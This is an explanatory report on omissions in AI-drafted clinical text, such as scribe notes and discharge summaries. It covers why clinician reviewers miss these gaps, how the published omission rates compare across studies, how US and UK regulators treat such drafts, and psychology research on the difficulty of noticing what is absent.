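# Omission errors in AI-generated clinical output: why reviewers miss them and how reviewers can be trained to find them

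## What an omission is and how AI drafts are reviewed

An omission in AI-generated clinical text is information that a later reader needs and that the consultation, chart or images establish, but that the text leaves out. It may be a symptom, a scan finding, a stopped drug or a planned follow-up. Hospitals and practices that use such text expect a clinician to read it and catch errors of every kind before anyone relies on it. A great deal of text now depends on this review. In *Beyond human ears*, Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) report that about 30% of physician practices use note-writing software, and cite one health system where more than 7,000 physicians used it in over 2.5 million patient encounters in 14 months.

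In this report, a *draft* is clinical text that an AI system has produced and no clinician has yet approved. The *source* is whatever the system worked from. The *reviewer* is the clinician who checks the draft and approves it.

### Four kinds of draft

The most familiar AI draft is the visit note. An ambient scribe, which is software often run on a phone, records the consultation and arranges the content under the usual headings of a clinical note. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* reports that the scribe drops small talk but keeps details such as a relative's recent cancer diagnosis, and that the doctor later reviews the note and signs it off. The recording is the source for the note, but the doctor was also in the room and remembers what the patient told her, at least until her memory blurs after the next few patients.

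The clinician also knows things that are not in the recording. A scribe works only from sound, as Topaz and colleagues point out, so it cannot document a patient's body language. Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, told KFF Health News that she now has to say her examination findings aloud for the scribe to document them. If she listens over the carotid artery, hears no murmur and doesn't say so, the finding will be missing from the note. This is not strictly an omission, because the source never established the finding, but she still has to add it.

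A chart summary condenses a patient's existing record. A discharge summary condenses the record of one hospital stay for the family doctor and anyone else who takes over the patient's care. Both draw on the chart, which includes admission notes, blood results, scan reports and letters. The reviewer may have written or read only part of it, and the doctor who signs may have joined the ward that morning. Much of the draft's appeal is that it saves someone from reading the whole chart, so reviewers often check these drafts when they know the patient's record least well.

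Reviewing an AI-drafted radiology report depends on what the software starts from. Some programs draft the report from the images, which the radiologist has on screen but may not have searched before reading the draft. Other programs write the short conclusion at the end from findings she has already dictated, so she is checking a summary of her own words.

The last kind is the reply to a patient's message on the clinic's online portal. The source is the message plus whatever parts of the chart the software receives. The reviewer reads the short message and can find the reply sensible without opening the chart. Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and the draft gives the usual dose but doesn't mention the poor kidney result in her chart from last month. Nothing in her message would lead the reviewer to that result.

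### Omissions, false statements and fair shortening

A *false statement* is something in the draft that is wrong or that the source does not support. Research papers often call it a commission error, and they call the unsupported kind a hallucination. KFF Health News describes a typical example, in which a note records a plan to follow up in two weeks that the doctor never mentioned. If the doctor had planned that follow-up and the note left it out, the error would be an omission. The harm could be just as great, but only the invented plan appears in the note for the reviewer to question.

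Topaz and colleagues note that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations while others include omissions, so a "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without its definition. Some errors are also close to the border between the two categories. For example, a summary might correctly report that the team started a blood thinner but leave out that they stopped it three days later after a bleed. The reader would then wrongly believe that the patient was still taking it. This counts as an omission because adding the missing fact would correct the draft.

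Much missing material is no loss. A summary that kept everything would be useless, and human authors often leave things out. Topaz and colleagues cite a pilot study by Song and colleagues of nurses on home visits, in which about half of the patient problems that came up in conversation were not recorded. Some of these problems fell outside the nurse's remit or did not seem severe enough to write down. Clinicians also remove things on purpose. In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England expects them to take out information about third parties if, in their professional opinion, it does not belong in the record.

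Missing information is an omission, rather than a legitimate shortening, if a later reader needs it. This judgement depends on who the reader is, because a surgeon's follow-up clinic and a family doctor need different information about the same hospital stay. The measured rate of omissions therefore depends partly on who counts them.

### The other meaning of "omission error"

Aviation researchers use "omission error" in a different sense, to mean a person's failure to act on a visible problem because the automation raised no alert. The usage has spread to medicine. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, divides the effects of over-trusting automated advice into commission errors, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite information that contradicts it, and omission errors, where a clinician fails to act because the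 AI gave no prompt.

Both terms can therefore describe either a fault in a text or a fault in someone's conduct. Here, *omission* means only a gap in the draft, and *unflagged miss* means a person's failure to act. An omission can lead to an unflagged miss. If a discharge summary leaves out a planned blood test and the family doctor, who uses the summary as her to-do list, never orders it, the summary contains an omission and the doctor has made an unflagged miss. An unflagged miss can also occur without a draft, as when a nurse overlooks a deteriorating patient because the monitor did not sound an alarm.

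### Three steps to finding an omission

To find an omission, a reviewer has to know that a fact exists, judge that it matters to the next reader, and notice that the draft leaves it out.

A 61-year-old woman goes into hospital with pneumonia. A CT scan of her chest confirms it and also shows a small nodule in the other lung. Most such nodules are harmless, but a few are early cancers, so the radiologist's report ends by recommending a repeat scan in six months. The woman recovers, and an AI system drafts her discharge summary, which states that a CT scan showed pneumonia and a small lung nodule, and lists her antibiotics. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it omits the recommendation to repeat the scan.

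In the first case, the reviewer does not know about the recommendation. He came on duty today, heard the patient's story from a colleague, and has never opened the scan report. The draft agrees with what he knows, so he would have to open the report to find the omission, and rereading the draft more slowly would not help.

A different reviewer has read the report and does know. She thinks of the summary as an account of the pneumonia, or assumes that the family doctor will receive the scan report separately, so she leaves the draft unchanged. Her mistake is one of judgement. Whether the missing line is an omission depends on the patient. If the woman were already dying of another disease, a repeat scan might do nothing for her, and leaving it out could be a fair way to shorten the summary.

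In the third failure, the reviewer has all the information she needs but still misses the omission. She read the report on Tuesday and agreed with it. On Friday, with six discharges to finish, she reads the draft from top to bottom, finds each sentence correct, and signs it without noticing that it leaves out the patient's need for another scan. If someone had asked her whether the patient needed one, she would have said yes at once.

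Failures at each step compound. If a reviewer completes each of the three steps nine times in ten, given that she completed the one before, she will find 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the omissions, or about 73%. If she has seen only half of the relevant facts in the chart, she will find 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40%, and even perfect judgement and attention to the draft could not raise this above 50%. These numbers are made up, and they ignore the chance that a reviewer will look for a fact she hasn't seen. For example, if she knows that nodules often need a second scan, the word "nodule" may prompt her to check. Still, the numbers suggest why a doctor checking her own visit note and a doctor checking a summary of an unread chart may need different kinds of help.

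Discharge summaries had omissions before AI was used to draft them. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) found that information about necessary follow-up care often arrives late, incomplete or not at all, and that patients have been harmed as a result, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail*.

### Who answers for an approved draft

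NHS England holds the clinician who uses an AI scribe "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters the record, and expects them to check the output every time, soon enough after the visit for the check to be meaningful. Once a clinician has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate, the organisation may delete the recording and transcript unless someone needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects privacy, but if the reviewer has missed an omission, it may also remove the evidence that anything is missing.

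Official wording tends to cover false statements better than omissions. Under NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders, users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving "any information generated by" the software. A reviewer could do this for every line of the nodule summary and still approve it, because the software did not generate the missing line about the repeat scan. Medical Protection (2026), which advises doctors in the UK, states more explicitly that doctors must ensure their notes do not omit potentially relevant information.

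Professional responsibility does not settle who is liable if a patient is harmed. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England calls liability "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law, and warns that a hospital trust may be liable because it cannot delegate its duty of care. In the United States, too, the doctor signs the note, and Topaz and colleagues describe liability for its errors as unresolved.

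### What outside checks exist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. Congress narrowed that category in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets the change. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the passages relevant to drafts. FDA treats generating patient summaries, including discharge papers, as a non-device function. Under a policy of enforcement discretion, it will not actively regulate software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, on the understanding that a clinician reviews, revises and finalises the result. The law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that this discretion does not extend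 to tools that analyse the image itself. The American College of Radiology (ACR) likewise reads the guidance as keeping image analysis that generates diagnostic recommendations under FDA oversight.

Most scribes fall outside this because their makers sell them as administrative tools. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital system MedStar Health, told HealthDay (2026) that there are no federal safeguards for vetting scribe software.

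Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), is loosening the requirements of its voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule that takes effect on December 28, 2026, removes the duty to give users background information on decision support tools, such as how developers built and tested them. It also removes risk-management duties for these tools and lets developers attest to safety-centred design instead of testing it and reporting the results, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. Officials argued that few clinicians looked at the background information. The American Hospital Association replied that trust and patient safety depend on it. The dispute has limited bearing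 on omissions because the old requirements concerned disclosure and usability and set no standard for how complete a drafted note must be.

Buyers can run their own tests. HealthDay reports that researchers compared 11 AI scribes for possible use in the Veterans Health Administration and found omissions particularly concerning. They did not name the vendors, for contractual reasons, so other hospitals cannot use the results to choose a product.

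In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, and whether software counts as a device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device, and neither is software that drafts a discharge summary from the record on the same terms. The same scribe becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even if the software is unchanged. A product that suggests diagnoses is also a device, as is one that files its transcripts and orders tests without a clinician's review. A product can offer "checks for potentially missing data", for the clinician to accept or reject, and remain outside device law. NHS England, however, wants suppliers to limit the risk that users ask a scribe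 to identify missing parts of the *consultation*, as opposed to the note.

Software that is not a device still has to meet NHS safety standards. The supplier must produce a clinical safety case, and the hospital must keep a hazard log. NHS England lists missing critical information as one such hazard. Outside scrutiny is light, however, because suppliers certify themselves for the national registry and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review from November 2025, before MHRA issued its guidance, counted 118 scribe products on offer to UK clinicians, nine of which explicitly claimed to be devices of the lowest risk class. HSSIB has since opened an investigation. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* warns that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents may not be mature enough to reveal emerging risks. HSSIB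 expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

For now, the reviewer is the main safeguard for most of these drafts, and there are competing explanations for why reviewers miss omissions. One is that an omission gives the reader nothing to check, because no sentence in the nodule summary is wrong and none points to the missing repeat scan. Another is automation complacency, the habit of checking automated output less than its error rate warrants. On this account, reviewers who check more should find more. A third is that people are badly suited to this search however hard they try, and that software should compare the draft with its source and find the gaps for them.

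## How often AI drafts leave things out, and who decides what is missing

All three explanations depend on AI drafts leaving out enough to matter. Researchers who have checked drafts have mostly found that they do, and in most of their counts omissions outnumber false statements. But the published omission figures range from about 3% to 86%. Some are percentages of sentences, some of notes and some of errors, and the people counting differed on what a note should contain.

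### What doctors report about drafts

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try an ambient scribe. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it for 7,545 visit notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. The doctors reported an omission in 64 drafts (18%) and a hallucination in 41 (11.5%). In 33 drafts (9.3%), they reported that the scribe had misused something someone said, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. These errors are also false statements, and adding them to the hallucinations gives 74 reports, compared with 64 for omissions.

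The survey asked doctors whether the draft left out anything they would have included if they had written the note themselves. The standard therefore depends on each doctor's habits, and a thorough note-taker will find more missing than a terse one. An omission also isn't counted if the doctor has forgotten the fact or doesn't notice it is missing, so 18% is probably too low.

Most of the reported omissions were minor. Doctors rated their potential harm on a scale that went up to 5, and gave 28 of the 64 a score of 1. Seven scored 4 or 5, which meant a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected the draft. One of those seven was a CT scan that the doctor had discussed, and another was what the patient said about weight loss and fatigue.

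The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the scribe wrote them. Doctors may still have read those 143, because some drafts need no changes. They had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated. An edit doesn't prove that a doctor looked for gaps, since she may only be rewording the draft to suit her style. Individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, which probably reflects their habits and specialties more than the quality of the drafts. Because the pilot reports edits and ratings separately, readers can't tell whether doctors put back the facts they had reported as missing.

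Omissions make up a much larger share of the problems reported in comments on chart summaries. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected feedback from ten doctors at UC San Diego who tested a summary tool in August and September 2024. The doctors commented on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments, finding 46 mentions of missing information and five of hallucinated or wrong information. One doctor pointed out that a summary left out her patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it.

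This ratio of nine to one describes only what ten doctors chose to write about. Nobody checked every summary against its chart, so 46 out of 147 is not an omission rate. The tool was also old. It ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, including both the notes and the summary. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits of this kind, and one doctor complained that the tool had summarised only two notes. If the transplant plan had been in a third note, the model would never have received it. That omission would have been just as bad for the doctor reading the summary, but a larger limit could fix it. The real summary left out a fact that the model had received.

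### What researchers find when they check the source

Researchers can use a transcript to count omissions that the doctor might not notice. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025 and compared each note with the transcript. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors. The median number per consultation ranged from one to six, depending on the scribe. Errors also varied by consultation, from a median of five in notes on a rash to a median of zero in notes on a headache, perhaps because the headache came with a clear diagnosis and plan. Longer notes did not reliably contain fewer errors.

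Four doctors then scored the severity of each error from 1 to 5. Only 5.3% of the omissions scored 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of the hallucinations and 17.6% of the other inaccuracies. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the serious errors.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company that sells AI scribes and so has an interest in the technology they evaluated. They had a language model write notes from 25 primary care consultations under each of 18 set-ups, 450 notes in all, and recruited 50 doctors to check the notes and transcripts sentence by sentence. The doctors marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences as omitted (3.45%) and 191 of 12,999 note sentences as hallucinated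 (1.47%). They classed 44% of the hallucinations but only 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. This amounted to 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions.

The 3.45% is an average over good and bad set-ups, so it does not describe any one product. With one prompt, the model made 24 major omissions across its 25 notes. A revised prompt reduced this to 10. When the model instead extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing, the number rose to 47.

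At UC Davis, too, doctors rated a smaller share of omissions as serious (7 of 64) than of hallucinations (9 of 41). A typical omission therefore seems less dangerous than a typical hallucination, but omissions as a group can do as much harm or more because there are so many.

Earlier experiments with GPT-4 are now mostly of historical interest. For the 2024 preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues asked the model to turn the notes from 100 emergency visits into discharge summaries. Junior emergency doctors found that 47% of the summaries omitted something relevant, most often an examination finding such as a heart murmur, and that 42% contained a hallucination. The hallucination figure is partly due to the test's design, because in 15 cases the model filled in words that the hospital had removed from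 the notes to protect patients' privacy.

Kernberg and colleagues (2024) prompted ChatGPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of consultations, and two experts scored the notes against a list of key elements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, report the result as 23.6 errors per case, 86.3% of them omissions, or about 20 omissions per case. That is several times what Draper and colleagues found with commercial scribes. Better software may not explain the whole difference, because the two teams used different cases and different lists of what the note should contain.

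Fox and colleagues' own study, a preprint from August 2026, covers the most recent products. Its lead author works at the AI company Composo, but none of the scribes tested is the authors' own. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and obtained 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors. Two language-model checkers, one of them the same model, then tried to refute each possible error, and a third checker settled any disagreement. A doctor among the authors later checked 21 of the 618 remaining findings and upheld 20.

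In this census, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. Omissions appeared in 15.4% of notes and made up 23.1% of the findings, so false statements were much more common. Some of the false statements were names and dates that the scribes invented because they had no patient record to work from. Excluding these, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. Some omissions were obvious. One scribe repeatedly left out the working diagnosis. In one case, a doctor told a patient that his symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note recorded her advice but not the diagnosis.

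### One set of errors, three different rates

Asgari and colleagues published their raw counts, so it is possible to express the same errors in three ways:

| Way of counting | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Average per note | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of the two kinds combined | 90% | 10% |

In the first row, omissions appear a little over twice as common as hallucinations. In the other two rows, the ratio is nine to one. The first row gives omissions as a percentage of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a percentage of note sentences, and the transcripts contain almost four times as many sentences as the notes. Much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the record, so a patient who chats about her holiday lowers the omission percentage without making the note any more complete.

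Taylor and colleagues report the share of notes with at least one omission, but none of the three figures gives this. The 1,712 omissions could be spread across all 450 notes or concentrated in a minority of them. The share of errors that are omissions is also a poor guide to progress. If a vendor eliminates most hallucinations but no omissions, that share will rise even though the notes have improved.

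The 18% from UC Davis and the census's 15.4% are close, and both are shares of notes. Fox and colleagues treat the two figures as consistent, but not as confirming each other. A doctor rating her own draft from memory and a panel of models set up to refute each error could easily reach similar totals by finding different omissions.

### How strict the count is

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the counting standard affects the census results. They took 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of their notes and had the same model judge them twice, using the same evidence. The model accepted 9.3% of the candidates when told to reject any that it had a defensible reason to reject, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one accepted error was 27.8% under the strict instruction and 96.5%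 under the lenient one.

According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England requires hospitals to obtain the scribe supplier's rate of errors and omissions but sets no standard for producing it. A supplier could therefore honestly give a buyer either of those percentages for the same product.

Under a strict standard, suspected omissions are particularly likely to be rejected. The panel accepted 24.6% of candidates for made-up content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. To confirm that a scribe invented a symptom, a checker only has to search the transcript for it. To confirm an omission, the checker must also decide that the fact belonged in the note, and there is usually an argument for leaving it out. When Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 rejected omissions, it classed 17 as immaterial and nine as unnecessary in that kind of note.

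Ten more of the 40 failed because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether such a case should count as an omission depends on how people read the note. Suppose the nodule summary mentioned the repeat scan in a paragraph about imaging but left it out of the follow-up list. The panel would say the fact was there, but a family doctor who goes straight to the follow-up list would never see it. Some researchers require each fact to appear in a particular section and would count the same note as incomplete.

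Practising doctors may accept more errors as genuine than the panel did. Fox and colleagues showed two doctors, one an author and one independent, a total of 13 errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, mixed with errors it had accepted. The doctors judged all 13 to be genuine. But they also accepted nearly everything else, so they may have been inclined to agree with any error they were shown. The census figure for omissions is best read as a minimum.

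### Whether graders agree on what matters

Graders often disagree about which facts matter. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a second preprint from the same team, mainly tests whether language models can detect omissions, but it also measures this disagreement. Pairs of models graded the importance of details from consultations. Cohen's kappa was 0.177 for two models working without written criteria and 0.662 for two models following a written rubric.

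Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the graders agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. If two graders sorted 100 facts into important and unimportant, and each called half of them important, they would agree on about 50 by chance. With a kappa of 0.177 they would agree on about 59, and with 0.662 on about 83. The models used three grades instead of two, so these numbers only give a sense of scale.

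The rubric may not account for all of the improvement in agreement. The first pair of graders were successive versions of one model family and graded 171 details, while the second pair came from different families and graded 683. Models from the same family should agree more often, so the change of graders probably doesn't explain the rise, but the new set of details might have been easier to grade. The models also graded more severely with the rubric than without it. Two graders can use a rubric to apply the same standard even if that standard is wrong for the surgeon or family doctor who will use the note.

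Clinicians also have trouble agreeing. The census cites work by Bergman and colleagues (2026), in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a measure similar to kappa. Reviewers in the emergency study by Williams and colleagues had 91.9% initial agreement on omissions, but this is a raw percentage and can't be compared directly with the 0.24. They checked each summary section by section, and most sections had no omission, so two reviewers could agree most of the time by finding nothing. They still agreed less often about omissions than about hallucinations (93.6%) or inaccuracies (95.8%).

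Some of this disagreement is reasonable. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters assessed summaries of phone calls in which one hospital arranged to send a heart attack patient to another. The raters criticised the summaries for leaving out test results and history the receiving team could have used, but often praised them for leaving out parts of the call the team didn't need.

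### Clinicians' notes as a yardstick

Comparing an AI draft with a clinician's note may not settle these arguments, because clinicians' notes leave things out too. Researchers often treat such notes as the correct answer and count whatever the AI draft lacks, using two public datasets, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, that pair consultations with reference notes written by clinicians. The second Fox preprint reports an audit of 98 of these notes against their own transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Of the 1,030 discrepancies of all grades in PriMock57, 574 (56%) were missing facts. Others were errors or cases of false certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

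In a test that relies on such notes, a scribe isn't penalized for leaving out whatever the clinician forgot, and may even be marked down for including it. However, the 100% figure also reflects a demanding standard, because Fox and colleagues checked whether facts from the transcript appeared in the note. They accept that a concise note can properly leave some out, so many of the 574 missing facts may have been sensible cuts. Even so, 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies were critical on their rubric, which is a large number for notes that researchers use as an answer key.

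The figures Asgari and colleagues report do not establish that AI drafts are as complete as clinicians' notes. They cite an estimate that human notes contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions, while their own AI notes averaged 3.8 omissions. They also say that their best set-ups brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers. But a different team produced the human figures under its own rules, and changing the rules can change a count severalfold.

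Reddy and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving both kinds of note to the same raters. This is apparently the Veterans Health Administration comparison that HealthDay reported. According to the census, 11 scribes and 18 human note-takers documented five standard primary care cases, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI notes scored lower on every part of the quality scale. Such scores can be unreliable. In a 2017 study of emergency notes, pairs of ratings on an earlier version of the scale barely correlated (r = 0.07). Using 30 raters should average out some of that noise, and a deficit on every part of the scale is hard to attribute to chance. However, the scores don't measure how many facts the notes left out.

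*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports completeness separately from other qualities. Raters gave the AI notes an average of 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and the doctors' notes 4.16, the smallest of the six gaps they recorded. On correctness, the AI notes scored 4.52 and the doctors' notes 4.90. By this measure, the AI notes fell further behind on correctness than on completeness. However, the raters were scoring their overall impression of each note, and a note can earn four out of five for completeness while omitting a follow-up scan that the patient needed.

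## The view that an omission gives the reader nothing to check

A reviewer who doubts a false statement can look it up in the chart or ask a colleague. When the output omits something, there is no statement to doubt, so the reviewer has to search the chart, or their own memory, for something they may not know is there.

On this view, reviewers can miss omissions without being lazy or too trusting. A conscientious reviewer could read every draft twice, trace each statement to the chart, correct all the false ones and still approve every omission. Extra effort would help only if it went into reading the source instead of the draft.

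The reviewer also has to judge whether a missing fact belongs in the draft, which can depend on the diagnosis. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who felt tired and dizzy, and whose AI-written history left out her trip to the mountains of Vermont. The omission matters little unless her doctor suspects Lyme disease.

### How much text each check involves

Sentence counts roughly show the difference in work. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that flags likely errors in AI-written medical summaries. They published the average length of the sources and the compression ratio, and dividing the first by the second gives the approximate length of the summaries.

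| Source and draft | Sentences in source | Compression | Sentences in draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, condensed into a discharge summary | 358.5 | 10.0× | about 36 |
| Hospital record, condensed into an account of the stay | 115.3 | 6.7× | about 17 |
| Consultation, condensed into a visit note | 52.0 | 1.8× | about 29 |
| Radiology findings, condensed into a short conclusion | 7.9 | 1.6× | about 5 |

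A reviewer checking a typical discharge summary for false statements has about 36 sentences to verify. Checking it for omissions means screening about 358 source sentences and deciding, for each one, whether the next reader needs it and whether the draft already covers it. For a visit note, the reviewer has 29 sentences to verify and 52 to screen. The transcripts that Asgari and colleagues used were longer, averaging about 110 sentences for notes that also averaged 29.

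The ten-to-one ratio for discharge summaries probably overstates the difference in work. Hospital staff often copy earlier text into new notes, so a chart contains fewer separate facts than sentences. In the discharge records, about 19% of the sentences that the software flagged as possible omissions repeated something it had already flagged. Verifying a statement in the draft also requires the reviewer to check the source. To show that a follow-up plan is invented, he has to search the chart and fail to find it. If he compared every draft sentence with every source sentence, verifying statements and finding omissions would each take 36 × 358, or about 12,900, comparisons.

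A statement gives the reviewer a place to start. If the draft lists seven days of amoxicillin, he opens the drug chart. He can also skip whatever he already knows to be true. To find an omission, he has to read the whole chart, because the missing fact could be in the last letter. The sentence counts can't be converted into minutes, but they suggest that the work of checking for omissions varies greatly between kinds of draft. A radiologist who checks a five-sentence conclusion against eight sentences of her own findings has little extra to read.

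### Experiments on noticing what is absent

Psychologists have found a similar asymmetry in much simpler tasks. In *Search Asymmetry*, Treisman and Souther (1985) showed eight students cards with 1, 6 or 12 circles and asked whether a target was among them. In one condition, the target was a circle with a short line through it among plain circles, and in the other it was a plain circle among circles with lines. Both tasks required the students to tell the same two shapes apart.

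Each additional circle added 4.0 milliseconds to the students' search time when the target had the line and 19.7 milliseconds when it lacked the line. On cards where every circle had a line, so there was no target, each one added 38.9 milliseconds. This suggests that the students checked the circles one by one and had to reach the last before they could answer "no". In displays of 12 circles, they missed 13.9% of the plain circles, while error rates in every other condition stayed below 4%.

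Treisman and Souther explain this *search asymmetry* by proposing that the visual system can detect a line somewhere in view without first working out which circle it crosses. A missing line produces no such signal, so the viewer has to inspect each circle.

The times in milliseconds don't apply to reading a chart, and the students' task was easier in one respect, because they knew they were looking for a plain circle and it was on the card. The missing recommendation isn't anywhere in the nodule summary, so a reviewer can read every word without coming across it.

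People and other animals also learn more readily from a feature's presence than from its absence, which psychologists call the *feature-positive effect*. *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, 2013) reviews earlier research on the effect, including work by Newman, Wolff and Hearst from 1980. In these experiments, learners distinguish two stimuli, one of which has an extra feature. They learn faster and make fewer mistakes if the feature marks the correct choice than if it marks the wrong one.

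Tufts University's *CONCEPTS* describes a classroom version that uses pairs of number patterns. Most students learn the rule within ten trials when it depends on something present, but almost none learn it within 20 when it depends on something absent. This is a teaching demonstration, but controlled experiments with adults had similar results. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature in Feature-Positive and Feature-Negative* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986), the feature was matching letters, and the group that could rely on its presence needed significantly fewer trials.

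According to Cherubini and colleagues, Newman and colleagues suggested that the effect arises because any particular event is usually rarer than its absence, so its occurrence gives people more information. Ignoring absences is also a sensible habit when reading a discharge summary, because a draft one-tenth the length of the chart leaves out most of it, and much of what is left out is unimportant. A reviewer who stopped at every absence would never finish, but one who ignores them all will also miss the repeat scan.

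Cherubini and colleagues tested whether people undervalue absences even when they know about them. They gave each of 126 students 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards with letters printed on them. Tables showed how common each letter was in each deck. The researchers then told the students which letters a single card had and which it lacked, and asked which deck it probably came from. In every problem, the letters on the card pointed to one deck and the missing letters to the other.

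A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how to weigh the two. Suppose 60 cards in deck 1 and 40 in deck 2 have a B, while 90 cards in deck 1 and 50 in deck 2 have a D. The card has a B but no D. If both decks were equally likely at the start, then:

odds in favour of deck 1 = (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.10 / 0.50) = 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

The B favours deck 1, but the missing D is stronger evidence for deck 2, which is more than three times as likely as deck 1. Someone who considers only the B will choose the less likely deck.

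The students' answers mostly followed the letters on the card. This was still largely true when the tables gave only the number of cards that *lacked* each letter. Students who relied more on the printed letters tended to be more confident.

These students knew what was missing, unlike a reviewer facing an omission, so the experiment concerns their judgement more than their ability to notice what is missing. A reviewer who has found an omission might make a similar mistake by deciding that a draft with so much correct detail is good enough.

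Doctors may be less prone to this bias. Cherubini and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead, which found that physicians diagnosing real patients did not significantly undervalue absent symptoms. The two researchers cautioned that the physicians may have been responding to other symptoms that were present. In any case, a doctor who asks about chest pain and hears "no" has an answer to work with, whereas nobody tells the reviewer that a scan recommendation is missing.

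Warnings can help too. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (2014), telling participants that the solution might be the absence of something reduced the effect.

### How people judge a shortened list

The experiments that most resemble reviewing a summary used charts of the reasons a car might not start. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) first reported them, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes them again. One group saw a chart of six kinds of fault, such as battery and fuel problems, plus a category for all other problems, and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category would cause. Two other groups saw charts that left out three of the six kinds of fault.

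The instructions warned everyone that the categories shown probably didn't cover all the possibilities. Anyone who allowed fully for the missing faults would have added those faults' share to "all other problems". The expected figures in the table come from the estimates of people who saw the full chart.

| Who saw the shortened chart | Faults removed | Expected share for "other" | Actual share |
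|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

When the chart lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief, the students moved about 16% of the missing share into "other", while the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. Only 29 mechanics took part, 16 of whom saw the shortened chart, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. Expertise would probably also help a reviewer without fully protecting her.

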